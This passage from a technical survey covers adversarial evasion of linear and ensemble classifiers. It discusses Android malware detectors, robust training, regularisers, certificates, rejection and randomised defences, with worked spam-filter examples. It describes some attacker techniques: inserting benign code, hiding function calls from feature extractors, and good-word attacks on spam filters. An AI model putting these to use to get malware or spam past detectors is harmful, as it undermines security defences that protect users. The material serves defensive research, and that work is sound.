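| DeepTrust | neural | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | linear, hardened | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | linear, limits on unstable weights | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | neural | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | linear | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

The linear Sec-SVM came second under the feature-level attack, well ahead of the neural C-PCT, but C-PCT detected three times as much malware as Sec-SVM under the program-level attack. DeepTrust did best under both attacks, but its designers reported the results, and it was not an official entrant in the program-level track.

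Every detector in the table did better against modified apps than against 100 changes to the vector. The constraints of modifying a real app probably explain part of the difference, but the program-level attacker also knew less, so we can't separate the two effects from these results. A third track, with no attacker, measured how well detectors performed on new apps over time. DREBIN came first, slightly ahead of DeepTrust.

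Herzog and colleagues compare more detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then gave it 400 newly labelled apps to train on each month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker knew the model and could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. "Evaded" is the percentage of previously detected malware that the attack got past the detector. The table gives this percentage first with modified apps kept out of the monthly training data, then with them included.

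| Detector | Type | F1, no attack | Evaded | Evaded, attacked apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | linear | 30.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Sec-SVM | linear, hardened | 26.9 | 100 | 85.8 |
| DREBIN+ | linear, no negative weights | 23.6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepDrebin | neural | 37.5 | 100 | 55.4 |
| DRMD | neural | 43.6 | 100 | 26.0 |
| MalSets | neural, additions can't lower the score | 38.4 | 0 | 0 |

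The ordinary neural detectors here were as easy to evade as the linear ones when they had not been retrained on attacked apps. Herzog and colleagues trace this to their first layer, which adds up a set of weights for every feature present. Benign features can cancel malicious ones in that sum, as they do in a linear score.

Retraining on attacked apps helped the neural detectors much more than DREBIN, which gained nothing. This may be because a linear detector like DREBIN can't learn to discount a benign feature only when malicious ones are also present.

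### Relying on what attackers can't do

Practical constraints limit the changes an attacker can make. Herzog and colleagues had 33,280 pieces of benign code to insert, but these produced only 3,143 distinct changes to the 10,000 features that most of their detectors used. The attacker could combine those changes but couldn't adjust each feature separately.

Despite that restriction, even an attacker who inserted pieces at random, without knowing the features, got an average of 62% of detected malware past the detectors that additions can fool. This figure may be too high for real apps, because Herzog and colleagues calculated how each insertion would change the features but did not build the modified apps. Scano and colleagues' findings suggest that many apps would break after so many insertions.

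A defender can also constrain the classifier. If attackers can only add features, they can't use those additions to evade a linear detector with no negative weights, because no addition can lower its score. DREBIN+ works this way, and its F1 is about 7 points lower as a result. MalSets offers the same guarantee with a higher F1, but still scores about 10 points below a similar model without the guarantee.

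The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove features. Scano and colleagues' attack does this by disguising function calls and addresses already in the app. Herzog and colleagues accept that such changes are feasible but leave them out of their tests. In the four-feature example, $(0,0,0,0)$ seemed useless to the attacker because the app could no longer send texts. If he can hide the call that sends texts from the extractor, a working app can have that vector, and its score falls from 2 to −3 without using any negative weight.

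## How far can training make the regions harder to leave?

Training can make evasion harder by including the effect of the attacker's best change in the training loss. For a linear classifier, this adds one simple term per rival class. The term depends on how the size of a change is measured, so a classifier trained against one kind of attack may be weak against another. No training method removes all weakness, because classes can lie close together and limited data never determines the weights exactly.

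### Training against the worst change

Crammer and Singer's joint method gives each training example a single slack, which depends on the rival class that comes closest to winning. If $y$ is the correct class and $g_j(x)$ is its score gap over rival $j$, the loss on the example is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j \ne y}\,\big[1 - g_j(x)\big]\Big).$$

Now let an attacker change $x$ by any $r$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. As in the distance formula, the gap over rival $j$ can fall by at most $\varepsilon \lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_*$, and some change achieves this. To cause the largest loss, the attacker picks a rival and the best change for that rival. He can take the two maxima in either order, so the worst loss is exactly

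$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j \ne y}\,\big[1 - g_j(x) + \varepsilon \lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_*\big]\Big).$$

For example, the three-word filter scores a message $3p$ for sale, $2m$ for sport and $v$ for politics. On the message $(2,1,1)$, sale leads sport by 4 and politics by 5, so the ordinary loss is zero. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$, the dual norms are 5 for sport and 4 for politics. The terms become $1 - 4 + 5 = 2$ and $1 - 5 + 4 = 0$, and the loss is 2. Training to reduce this loss would change the weights, even though the filter already labels this message correctly by more than the margin of 1 that the ordinary loss requires.

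The robust loss is still convex in the weights, because a norm is convex and so is a maximum of convex functions. Under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ cost it can also be written with linear constraints. Robust training of a linear classifier is therefore tractable, whereas for a neural network even finding the worst change to one input is usually hard.

The formula is exact because Crammer and Singer's loss depends on only one rival at a time. Weston and Watkins's loss adds up the shortfalls against all rivals, and a single change to the input can't always maximize every shortfall at once. For example, a spammer who can add only one word can add "match" to increase the shortfall against sport or "vote" to increase the shortfall against politics, but not both. Adding the dual-norm term to each rival's shortfall therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst loss.

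### When robustness is the same as regularisation

The extra term looks like a regulariser, the part of a training objective that keeps weights small. For two classes, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2009 that the two can be identical. Demontis and colleagues use this result to explain which regulariser suits which attack. In it, the attacker has one budget $c$ to divide among all the training examples:

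$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert \le c}\ \sum_i \big(1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - u_i) + b)\big)_+ \;=\; c\,\lVert w \rVert_* + \sum_i \big(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)_+ .$$

Here $u_i$ is the change to example $i$, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

Moving example $i$ by $u_i$ raises its loss by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* \lVert u_i \rVert$, so an attacker with a total budget of $c$ can raise the total loss by at most $c\lVert w \rVert_*$. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one example that has a positive loss. If every example had zero loss and some margin to spare, the first part of the change would only use up that margin, and the total loss would rise by less than the limit.

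The proof therefore requires that, for every choice of weights, at least one training example has positive loss. This is guaranteed if the data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier labels every training example correctly. Text data with more features than examples, such as Xiao and colleagues' newsgroup data, are usually separable, although Demontis and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions, including non-separability, as mild and easy to check. On separable data, the regularised objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so minimising it is a reasonable but pessimistic form of robust training. The multi-class formula above doesn't require non-separability, because it gives each example its own limit $\varepsilon$.

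With more than two classes, a shared budget no longer leads to a single regulariser. The total loss rises by at most $c$ times the largest dual norm of the difference between any two classes' weight vectors. The attacker may not be able to reach this limit, since the two classes with the largest difference may not be competing on any example with a positive loss.

### Even weights or sparse weights

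The regulariser has to match the attacker's cost. For example, suppose a two-class filter with four words and a constant of zero receives the message $(3,1,1,1)$. One version of the filter has the weight difference $(1,1,1,1)$ and a gap of 6. Another uses only the first word, with the weight difference $(1,0,0,0)$ and a gap of 3. The last two columns show how far the message is from each boundary.

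| Attacker's cost | Matching penalty on the weight difference | Distance, even weights | Distance, one word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | largest entry | 6 | 3 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | 3 | 3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | sum of entries | 1.5 | 3 |

An attacker trying to change as few words as possible has to delete the entire message to bring the even filter to a tie, but only half of it for the one-word filter. If he can instead change every feature slightly, the even filter is weaker, because all four changes affect its score.

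Penalising the largest weight lets the others grow until they match it. Demontis and colleagues note that, under strong regularisation, the weights tend to end up equal in absolute value. Equal weights suit the spam problem but conflict with sparsity, because a filter that gives every word the same influence has no zero weights to discard. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights produces many zeros but allows a few weights to be large.

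Their compromise is the octagonal regulariser,

$$(1-\rho)\,\lVert w \rVert_1 + \rho\,\lVert w \rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The first part pushes unhelpful weights to zero and the second holds down the largest. Raising $\rho$ gives up sparsity for security. (With two weights, the pairs that have the same penalty form an octagon.) Training remains a linear programme.

Demontis and colleagues compared five support vector machines that differed only in the regulariser: ordinary $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$, octagonal, and the elastic net, which mixes $\ell_1$ and squared $\ell_2$. The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam e-mails, with 200 features, each recording whether a particular word was present. The PDF data were the keyword counts described earlier, from about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files. In each of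 five runs, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, trained on half, and attacked the malicious ones in the other half.

The attacker knew the weights and changed more and more features. Performance fell most slowly for the $\ell_\infty$ machine on both data sets, as the theory predicts. The octagonal machine was reasonably secure and had much sparser weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the $\ell_\infty$ machine can "drastically outperform" the ordinary one against sparse attacks.

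The training sets were small, and the tuning procedure rewarded even and sparse weights as well as accuracy. The comparison therefore shows what each of the five regularisers can do when its user will give up some accuracy for security. Tuning all five for accuracy alone might give different results.

A test on handwritten digits supports the other half of the theory, though it was only an illustration with a single image. Demontis and colleagues disguised a 9 as an 8, once under $\ell_1$ cost and once under $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ and octagonal SVMs resisted the $\ell_1$ attack better, while the standard and elastic-net SVMs resisted the $\ell_2$ attack better.

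Training can also limit each weight directly. If features are binary and no weight exceeds $B$ in absolute value, an attacker facing a score of $s$ must change at least $s/B$ features, or ten when $s = 5$ and $B = 0.5$. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector in the previous section, takes this approach. It withstood changes to its feature vectors better than DREBIN, but it missed more unmodified malware and was still easy to evade with borrowed code.

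### Even weights in every class are not enough

Demontis and colleagues worked with two classes, where a single weight vector describes the boundary. With more classes, the robust loss depends on the differences between weight vectors, and these can be uneven even if every class has perfectly even weights. For example:

- lifestyle has weights $(1, 1, 1, 1)$;
- politics has weights $(1, 1, 1, -1)$.

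All the weights have the same absolute value, so each class scores the maximum of 1 on Demontis and colleagues' measure of evenness (the average absolute weight divided by the largest). But the difference between the two classes' weights is $(0, 0, 0, 2)$, which has the lowest possible evenness, $1/4$. The classes differ only in their weight on the fourth word, and each copy of that word reduces the gap between their scores by 2.

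Uneven weights can also be harmless. Adding 10 to the fourth weight of every class makes each class look dominated by one word, but leaves the differences between classes' weights and all the labels unchanged. The evenness of weights within each class is therefore a poor indicator of how easy a multi-class filter is to evade.

Limiting the weights of each class still gives some protection. If no weight exceeds $B$ in absolute value, no entry of the difference between two classes' weights exceeds $2B$, so a word can narrow the gap between their scores by at most $2B$. One-versus-rest training with an $\ell_\infty$ penalty on each classifier keeps this guarantee. However, it can needlessly limit weights that several classes share and that have no effect on the choice between them. Penalising the largest entry of each difference avoids this, but requires training the classes jointly.

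### Features that are only present or absent

A dual-norm penalty guards against attacks that may never happen, such as changing a feature by a fractional amount or altering legitimate mail. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik model the attack more closely for binary features. Each spam message in the training data represents one spammer, who sees the filter and then makes the smallest change that gets the message accepted, or leaves it alone if that change would exceed his limit. The defender wants the weights that minimise the loss after all the spammers have responded.

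For linear classifiers with an $\ell_1$ regulariser, Li and Vorobeychik write this as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The full programme is too large to solve because $D$ binary features give $2^D$ possible messages. Their method starts from a few random attacks, solves the programme for those, and computes new attacks on the resulting weights. It adds these to the programme and repeats until no new attacks appear. It also saves time by grouping the spam into 100 clusters and treating the average of each cluster as one spammer.

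The programme copes with only dozens of features. Li and Vorobeychik therefore also offer a simpler procedure that works with any training method:

1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. Compute each spammer's best reply to it.
3. Add the altered messages to the training data, still labelled as spam, and keep the originals.
4. Retrain, and stop when step 2 produces no new messages.

If the best reply in the first round is to add "recipe", the second round includes spam that contains "recipe", so the word becomes weaker evidence that a message is harmless. The procedure usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds and could handle thousands of features.

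The method also guarantees an upper bound on the defender's loss under attack. When it stops, the training data contain every spammer's best reply to the final weights, so the training loss includes the loss on those replies and is at least as large as the loss under attack. The bound may be loose, because the data also contain replies to earlier filters that no longer matter. It also assumes that step 2 finds the best reply, and finding it is hard in general for binary features. Li and Vorobeychik use a greedy search with random restarts and report that few restarts are usually enough. Replacing the original messages with altered ones, a common shortcut when training neural networks, removes the guarantee.

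The exact method and retraining were both tested on three e-mail collections and on MNIST digits. The smaller e-mail sets were Ling-spam, with 481 spam messages, and a public set of 4,601 messages. The exact method clearly outperformed an ordinary support vector machine, one with an $\ell_\infty$ penalty, and two versions of an earlier game-based method. Retraining did nearly as well. It also remained effective when the simulated attacker behaved differently from the one in training, which matters because a defender can only guess at spammers' costs.

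The procedure extends directly to more classes. The defender lists the classes whose senders will adapt and the classes those senders want their messages to be assigned to. In the pharmaceutical example, spam senders adapt their messages to be classified as lifestyle, while politics and sport messages stay unchanged.

### Proving that an input is safe

Once a linear classifier is trained, anyone who knows its weights can prove how large a change each input can withstand. If class $k$ wins on $x$ and

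$$g_j(x) > \varepsilon\,\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert_* \quad \text{for every rival } j,$$

then no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters the label, because no such change can close any of the gaps. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, state this certificate for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes. Checking it takes $K-1$ comparisons per input. The share of test inputs that pass at a given $\varepsilon$ is a measure of security that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

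The proof shows that the condition is sufficient. For a purely linear classifier whose features can take any value, it is also necessary, because some change of size $g_j(x)/\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert_*$ always makes rival $j$'s score equal to class $k$'s. The largest certified change is therefore the same size as the smallest change needed for untargeted evasion. This is unusual, because certificates for neural networks generally leave a gap between the largest change they certify and the smallest change an attack can find.

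With feature bounds, the certificate is still valid but may understate the minimum evasion cost. For the message $(2,1,1)$ under $\ell_1$ cost, it guarantees safety only up to $4/3$, although a spammer who can't delete words needs changes with a total cost of 2. Solving one linear programme per rival gives the exact minimum.

Steunou and colleagues use the certificate to argue for sparse features. Their classifiers first reduce an image to between 100 and 200 components, each a weighted sum of pixels. In ordinary principal component analysis, nearly every pixel contributes to every component. In the sparse version, only about 5% of each component's weights are nonzero, which reduces how far an $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift it. For example, if an attacker moves every pixel by $0.1$, a component with a weight of $0.1$ on each of 100 pixels shifts by 1. One with a weight of $0.5$ on each of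 four pixels shifts by only $0.2$, although both weight vectors have length 1.

In the experiments, a small neural network then classified the components. On MNIST, a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to $0.1$ reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At $0.2$, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. The network was also better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in small greyscale photographs when it used sparse components. The advantage was smaller under $\ell_2$ attacks, and slight against an attacker who could only query the model.

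These results don't test the certificates, which require the final classifier to be linear. The theory for $\ell_2$ is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper argues that sparsity shrinks the largest factor by which the projection can stretch a change. But with components of length 1, as the paper defines them, that factor can't be less than 1, and ordinary principal component analysis already achieves 1, so sparse components can't improve on it. Whether the certified distance grows then depends on the score gaps, which the theory takes as given.

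This support for sparse weights is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' support for even ones. In the example with two components, a single pixel has a weight of $0.5$ in the sparse component and $0.1$ in the even one, so an attacker limited in how many pixels they can change gets five times the effect per pixel from the sparse component.

### When classes are too close together

If an attacker can turn two examples from different classes into the same input, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the loss that this makes unavoidable. Its bounds hold for all classifiers, linear or not, including those that output probabilities.

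The lower bound on the error rate depends on how many classes the attacker can bring together at one point. Take three equally common examples, one per class, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, an $\ell_2$ attacker can't move any two to the same point, so an error rate of zero is possible. From $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker can do this with any two, and the best classifier splits its probability equally between the two classes at that point, which gives an error rate of $1/2$. From about $1.15$ the attacker can move all three to the centre, and the lowest possible error rate is $2/3$, the same as for random guessing.

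For a larger data set, the same reasoning gives a linear programme. Each training example receives a number between 0 and 1, the probability with which a classifier could label it correctly under attack. If the attacker can move a set of examples from different classes to the same point, their numbers can add up to at most 1. Maximising the average of all the numbers gives the best possible accuracy under attack. García Trillos and García Trillos extend this result to other losses, including cross-entropy, the most common loss for training neural networks. In their example of three clouds of 20 points each in the plane, the minimum loss rises with $\varepsilon$ until it equals that of a classifier that gives every class a probability of $1/3$.

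For long texts, this limit may apply only when the attacker can make far more changes than an attack needs. If the two closest training messages from different newsgroups differ by 200 words, the bound is zero until the attacker can change 100 words in each. Xiao and colleagues disguised their advertisement with a few dozen changes. If the 200-word assumption holds, overlap between the classes can't explain why so few changes were enough, and some other classifier could in principle have resisted the attack on the training data.

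### What a flat boundary can't do

Linear classifiers have a stricter limit. Let $\mu_k$ and $\mu_j$ be the average inputs of two classes. The signed distance of an input from the plane where the classes tie is $(n \cdot x + c)/\lVert n \rVert_*$, where $n$ is the weight difference and $c$ the difference in constants. Averaging this over each class and subtracting gives

$$\frac{n \cdot (\mu_k - \mu_j)}{\lVert n \rVert_*} \le \lVert \mu_k - \mu_j \rVert .$$

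The left side is the average distance of class $k$ from the plane plus the average distance of class $j$, with inputs on the wrong side counted as negative. If the classifier labels both classes correctly, their average evasion costs therefore sum to at most the distance between their averages. If sale messages average $(2,1,1)$ and sport messages average $(1,2,1)$, the $\ell_1$ distance is 2, so the two average evasion costs cannot both exceed one word for any linear filter that labels all the messages correctly.

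This is why *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* finds that accurate linear classifiers are easy to evade when two classes have similar averages. A nonlinear classifier can avoid this limit. Suppose one class has inputs at $-5$ and $5$ on a single feature, and the other has inputs at 0. Both averages are 0, and a linear classifier can't separate the classes, but a rule that checks whether the feature is within $2.5$ of zero separates them and keeps every input $2.5$ away from the nearest boundary.

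### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Rewriting a spam message as a recipe isn't much of an attack, because the new label is correct. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies changes that fool a two-class classifier without altering the score under the true rule. It assumes that the true rule is also linear, with weights $w_\star$, and that the learned weights $\hat w$ differ slightly from them.

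Suppose that whether a message is spam really depends only on "pills", with a weight of 1, but the filter has also learned a weight of $-0.5$ for "recipe". A message containing each word once has a learned score of $0.5$. The good word attack exploits this kind of error by adding another "recipe", which lowers the learned score to zero while the true score stays at 1.

In general, the attacker can only move at right angles to $w_\star$, so only the part of $\hat w$ at right angles to $w_\star$ helps him. Under $\ell_2$ cost, with constants of zero, such an attack of size $\varepsilon$ exists exactly when

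$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat w_\perp \rVert_2 \ge |\hat w \cdot x| ,$$

where $\hat w_\perp$ is that part. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance $1/D$ in each feature, so that a typical input has length 1, the share of inputs open to attack is

$$2\,\Phi\big(\varepsilon \sqrt{D}\,\sin\theta\big) - 1 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 features and changes of 1% of the input's length, an attacker can flip the labels of 38% of inputs if the angle is 30 degrees, and 8% if it is about 6 degrees. Without the restriction on the true score, he can flip 68% in either case. The remaining attacks work by moving inputs towards the true boundary or across it.

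Better training can reduce the angle but not remove it. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that, when the true weights can take any values, even the best possible estimate from a finite number of examples per feature is slightly misaligned with them. The estimate's error rate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples per feature. If the true weights are sparse or can take only certain fixed values, however, enough data may reveal them exactly. In the calculations for trained classifiers, errors under attack fell steadily as the amount of data increased, and errors from attacks that preserve the true score fell faster than the total.

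The analysis covers two classes, but the problem is unlikely to be smaller with more. With $K$ classes, a change to the input preserves all the true score gaps if it is orthogonal to the $K-1$ true weight differences. Text has far more features than classes, so the attacker has nearly as many independent directions for such changes as there are features, and the learned weights may be wrong in any of them.

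### The extra data that robust training needs

Robust training also makes the training loss a less reliable guide to the loss on new inputs. Suppose that training on $N$ examples with two classes keeps the $\ell_2$ length of the weight vector below $W$. The usual bounds on the difference between the two losses then contain an extra term of the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon \max \lVert w \rVert_*}{\sqrt N} ,$$

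where the maximum is over all the weight vectors that training allows. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which can be as large as $W\sqrt D$ when the weights are even. To keep this term the same size, four times as many features require four times as many examples. With 61,188 features, the factor $\sqrt D$ is about 247.

The factor disappears if the regulariser matches the attack, because limiting the sum of the weights to $W$ limits the extra term to $\varepsilon W/\sqrt N$, regardless of the number of features. Vilucchio and colleagues also recommend the dual norm and cite earlier results that favour it, including work by Yin and colleagues from 2019. Against a spammer limited by the number of words changed, even the ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty avoids the factor, because no single weight can exceed the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

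## Does it help to reject inputs, combine classifiers or randomise?

Rejecting strange inputs, combining classifiers and randomising can each make evasion harder, but much of the benefit disappears when the attacker knows about the defence and plans for it. Limiting the number of queries slows attackers who rely on queries, but it also restricts honest users.

### Refusing inputs far from the training data

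The regions of a text classifier extend to infinity, so a message unlike anything in the training data can still get a confident label. Refusing messages with low scores doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the three-word filter, which scores $3p$ for sale, $2m$ for sport and $v$ for politics, refuses any message whose highest score is below 3. It refuses $(0,0,2)$, an ordinary message that contains "vote" twice, but accepts the earlier message that repeats "price" 200 times, because that message's highest score is far above 3.

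With this rule, the filter is a multi-class linear classifier in which refusal is an extra class with zero weights and a constant of 3. One extra class is far too few to make the regions of a text classifier bounded.

The rule makes evasion slightly harder. From $(2,1,1)$, lowering "price" by $4/3$ used to be enough to reach sport, but the filter now rejects the result because its highest score is only 2. The smallest successful change lowers "price" by 1 and raises "match" by $1/2$, for a total of $3/2$. An attacker who sees only labels and changes one feature at a time will miss this option and need a total change of 2. The corner search no longer has its guarantee, because the inputs that are useless to the attacker now include the rejected ones as well as the sale region, and together they don't form a convex set.

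To close off the regions, the scores have to fall as an input moves away from the training data. A support vector machine with an RBF (radial basis function) kernel has this property. Its score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{i,k}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert_2^2} + b_k ,$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples and $\gamma > 0$ sets how quickly their influence fades. The coefficients $\alpha_{i,k}$ are positive or zero for examples of class $k$ and negative or zero for the others. Far from all the examples, the sum vanishes and the score approaches $b_k$. If every $b_k$ is negative, the classifier can refuse any input with no positive score, and the accepted regions are bounded. Like other kernel machines, it is slower than a linear classifier.

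### The iCub robot

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tested this form of rejection on the object recogniser of iCub, a humanoid robot. iCub learns new objects from a human teacher but lacks the computing power to retrain a whole neural network each time. It therefore uses a pretrained network to turn each photograph into 4,096 features, and a one-versus-rest linear classifier to identify the object from those features.

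The data were photographs of 28 objects, four each of seven types such as cups and plates. Since the robot has trouble telling one cup from another, Melis and colleagues also ran tests with only seven objects, one of each type. The training and test sets each had 100 photographs per object. The researchers compared a linear support vector machine, one with an RBF kernel, and the same RBF machine with rejection. The attacker knew the whole system and tried to give a wrong class the largest possible lead by changing pixels, with a limit on the $\ell_2$ size of the change.

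As the limit rose, the linear machine and the ordinary RBF machine lost accuracy at similar rates in both untargeted and targeted attacks. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most of the tests. It even rose at first, probably because slightly altered photographs landed far from all the training data and the classifier refused them. Refusing an altered photograph evidently counted as correct. A stricter threshold, which made each one-versus-rest machine miss 5% more examples of its own class, improved security further but also made the classifier refuse more unaltered photographs. The robot can deal with a refusal by asking its teacher what the object is.

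Larger changes to a photograph still defeated the defence because they moved its features in among those of another class, where no rule based on the same features could distinguish it from a genuine example. In one targeted attack, the system classified a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup after barely visible changes to the image. Melis and colleagues also simulated a sticker by confining the changes to the bottle's label, but they didn't make a real sticker and show it to the robot.

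The attack was so effective partly because the neural network magnifies certain changes. Random pixel noise of $\ell_2$ size 10 moved the features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial change of the same size moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far. Melis and colleagues conclude that replacing the final classifier can only mitigate the problem. The gain they measured may be an overestimate, because the attacker's objective compares the scores of the top classes and has no term for avoiding rejection. An attacker who knew the rejection rule could also require the winning score to be positive.

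Word counts don't pass through such a network, so an attacker can imitate another class's features only by using its words. That helps the defender only if the rule measures distance to the right examples. Suppose a filter rejects messages more than 250 words away from every training message, because honest messages are often 200 words away. A spam message that starts 150 words from its nearest training message and changes 50 words ends up at most 200 away, so the filter accepts it. The rule would do better if it measured distance to training messages of the class the filter is about to output, because the spammer would then have to write something that resembles real lifestyle mail.

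### Averages and votes

Averaging the scores of several linear classifiers produces another linear classifier. With $n$ classifiers, the average score for class $k$ is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(w_k^{(i)} \cdot x + b_k^{(i)}\big) = \bar w_k \cdot x + \bar b_k ,$$

where $\bar w_k$ and $\bar b_k$ are the average weights and constant. The regions are still convex, with at most one facet per rival, and all the attacks on a single classifier still work. Averaging may help by spreading the weights more evenly, but training can do that directly.

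Voting, by contrast, can produce regions that are not convex, as pairwise classifiers can. Suppose three two-class filters each count a different word and block a message if that word occurs at least twice. If the majority decides, the combined filter accepts $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0)$ but blocks their midpoint, $(2,2,0)$, so the accepted region is not convex. It also blocks $(0,2,2)$ but accepts $(1,2,1)$, the midpoint of $(2,2,0)$ and $(0,2,2)$, so the blocked region is not convex either.

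Under voting, a spammer whose message is $(3,3,3)$ has to lower two of the counts to 2, a total change of 2. If the filters instead average their scores, $p-2$, $m-2$ and $v-2$, they block any message whose counts add up to at least 6, and the total change needed is 3. Voting lets the spammer evade with a smaller change here, but that change is harder to find with label queries, because changing the count of a single word never alters the majority's decision.

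A defender who hopes a combination of classifiers will be more secure therefore has to specify which kind of attacker it should stop. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) observed in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* that the use of combined classifiers in security rested mainly on intuition. They examined two common ways of combining classifiers, using the SpamAssassin filter as a case study.

### Label queries against a combination

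When two-class linear filters are combined, the accepted region is convex if a message is blocked whenever any filter flags it, and the blocked region is convex if a message is blocked only when all the filters flag it, because each region is an intersection of half-spaces. When features can take any value, the methods of Nelson and colleagues therefore apply to both rules, and an attacker can find a near-minimal disguise with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features.

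This guarantee fails when each word is only present or absent. Suppose a system uses two linear filters and blocks a message only if both flag it. The vocabulary has 100 words. The first filter accepts only the message containing all 100. The second accepts only the message containing all 25 words from a secret list and no others. (It adds 1 for each secret word, subtracts 1 for every other word, and requires a score above 24.5.) The attacker's spam contains none of the 100 words, and the attacker knows that the system accepts the message containing all of them.

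The best disguise adds the 25 secret words, but every wrong guess gets the same answer and rules out only one of about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets. An attacker who gives up has to use the known message, which has four times the adversarial cost. For a single linear filter with such features, Lowd and Meek could guarantee a disguise with at most twice the minimum cost, using a manageable number of queries. Combining two filters can therefore make the worst case far harder for the attacker.

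The difficulty arises when filters share words. Suppose several linear filters use word lists with no words in common, the attacker knows the lists, and the system blocks a message if any filter flags it. The attacker starts from an accepted message and replaces only the words on one list with those from his spam. The words on the other lists are still accepted, so the system's answer depends only on that one list's filter. He can run Lowd and Meek's algorithm on each list in turn and combine the results. Each part changes at most twice as many words as necessary, so the whole disguise does too.

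*On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies unions and intersections of half-spaces. On his *Research* page, Lowd says the results show that non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to attacks like those on linear ones. The two examples above suggest that how hard a combination is to evade depends heavily on how its component filters share features.

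### When the attacker knows every classifier

If the attacker knows all the weights, a combination of linear classifiers gives much less protection. He can make $n$ classifiers output the same chosen class by putting the constraints for each one into one linear programme, which then has $n(K-1)$ constraints. For five newsgroup filters with 20 classes each, that is 95. The programme has no solution if the classifiers' regions for that class don't overlap, but classifiers that are all accurate must agree on most real examples of the class, so their regions overlap.

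Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study a harder version of the problem. The defender picks one of $n$ known classifiers at random, and the attacker may not be able to fool all of them with one change to the input. Perdomo and Singer treat this as a game in which the defender chooses how often to use each classifier and the attacker chooses a change of limited size, possibly at random from several.

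Together, $n$ linear classifiers with $K$ classes divide the space of inputs into at most $K^n$ convex pieces, one for each combination of labels. For given probabilities of using each classifier, the attacker can find the smallest change that reaches each piece, then pick the affordable piece with the highest expected error. To find a good random mixture of changes, he repeats three steps:

1. Start with equal weights on the classifiers and compute the best single change.
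2. Shift weight towards the classifiers that this change failed to fool.
3. Compute the best change against the new weights, and continue.

At the end, the attacker picks at random among the changes he has found. The number of pieces grows exponentially with $n$, and Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best change is NP-hard if the number of classifiers can grow with the number of features. For a small, fixed number of classifiers, finding the best change takes polynomial time.

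The test used five linear support vector machines that distinguished the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Each was trained with a different random 75% of the pixels set to zero, so that the classifiers would differ, but all were still over 97% accurate. The attacks used 100 images that all five had labelled correctly and changed each image by at most 1.3 in $\ell_2$ norm.

| Attack | Mean accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best one |
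|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 80% | 100% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 31.4% | 55% |
| Best single change against all five | 12% | 30% |
| Random mixture of changes | 13.4% | 16.8% |

Attacking one classifier left the mean accuracy at 80%, as expected if the attack fooled its target but none of the other four. This is good evidence that diversity protects against an attacker who knows only one classifier. When the attacker knows all five, the mean accuracy falls to 12%. The random mixture does slightly worse than that on average, but it leaves the defender no good classifier to switch to. The attack on the averaged classifier needed changes 60% larger to reduce the accuracy of the defender's best classifier as much.

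Perdomo and Singer also tested five neural networks that recognise photographs. The best network's accuracy was 24.2% under an approximate version of the method, compared with 55% under an attack on the networks' average.

More recent work suggests that some tests of randomised classifiers have used attacks that were too weak, which may have made the classifiers look more robust than they are. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) sets out two properties that an attack on a random mixture of classifiers should have, and shows that existing attacks lack at least one of them. It also introduces an attack with guarantees for two-class linear classifiers.

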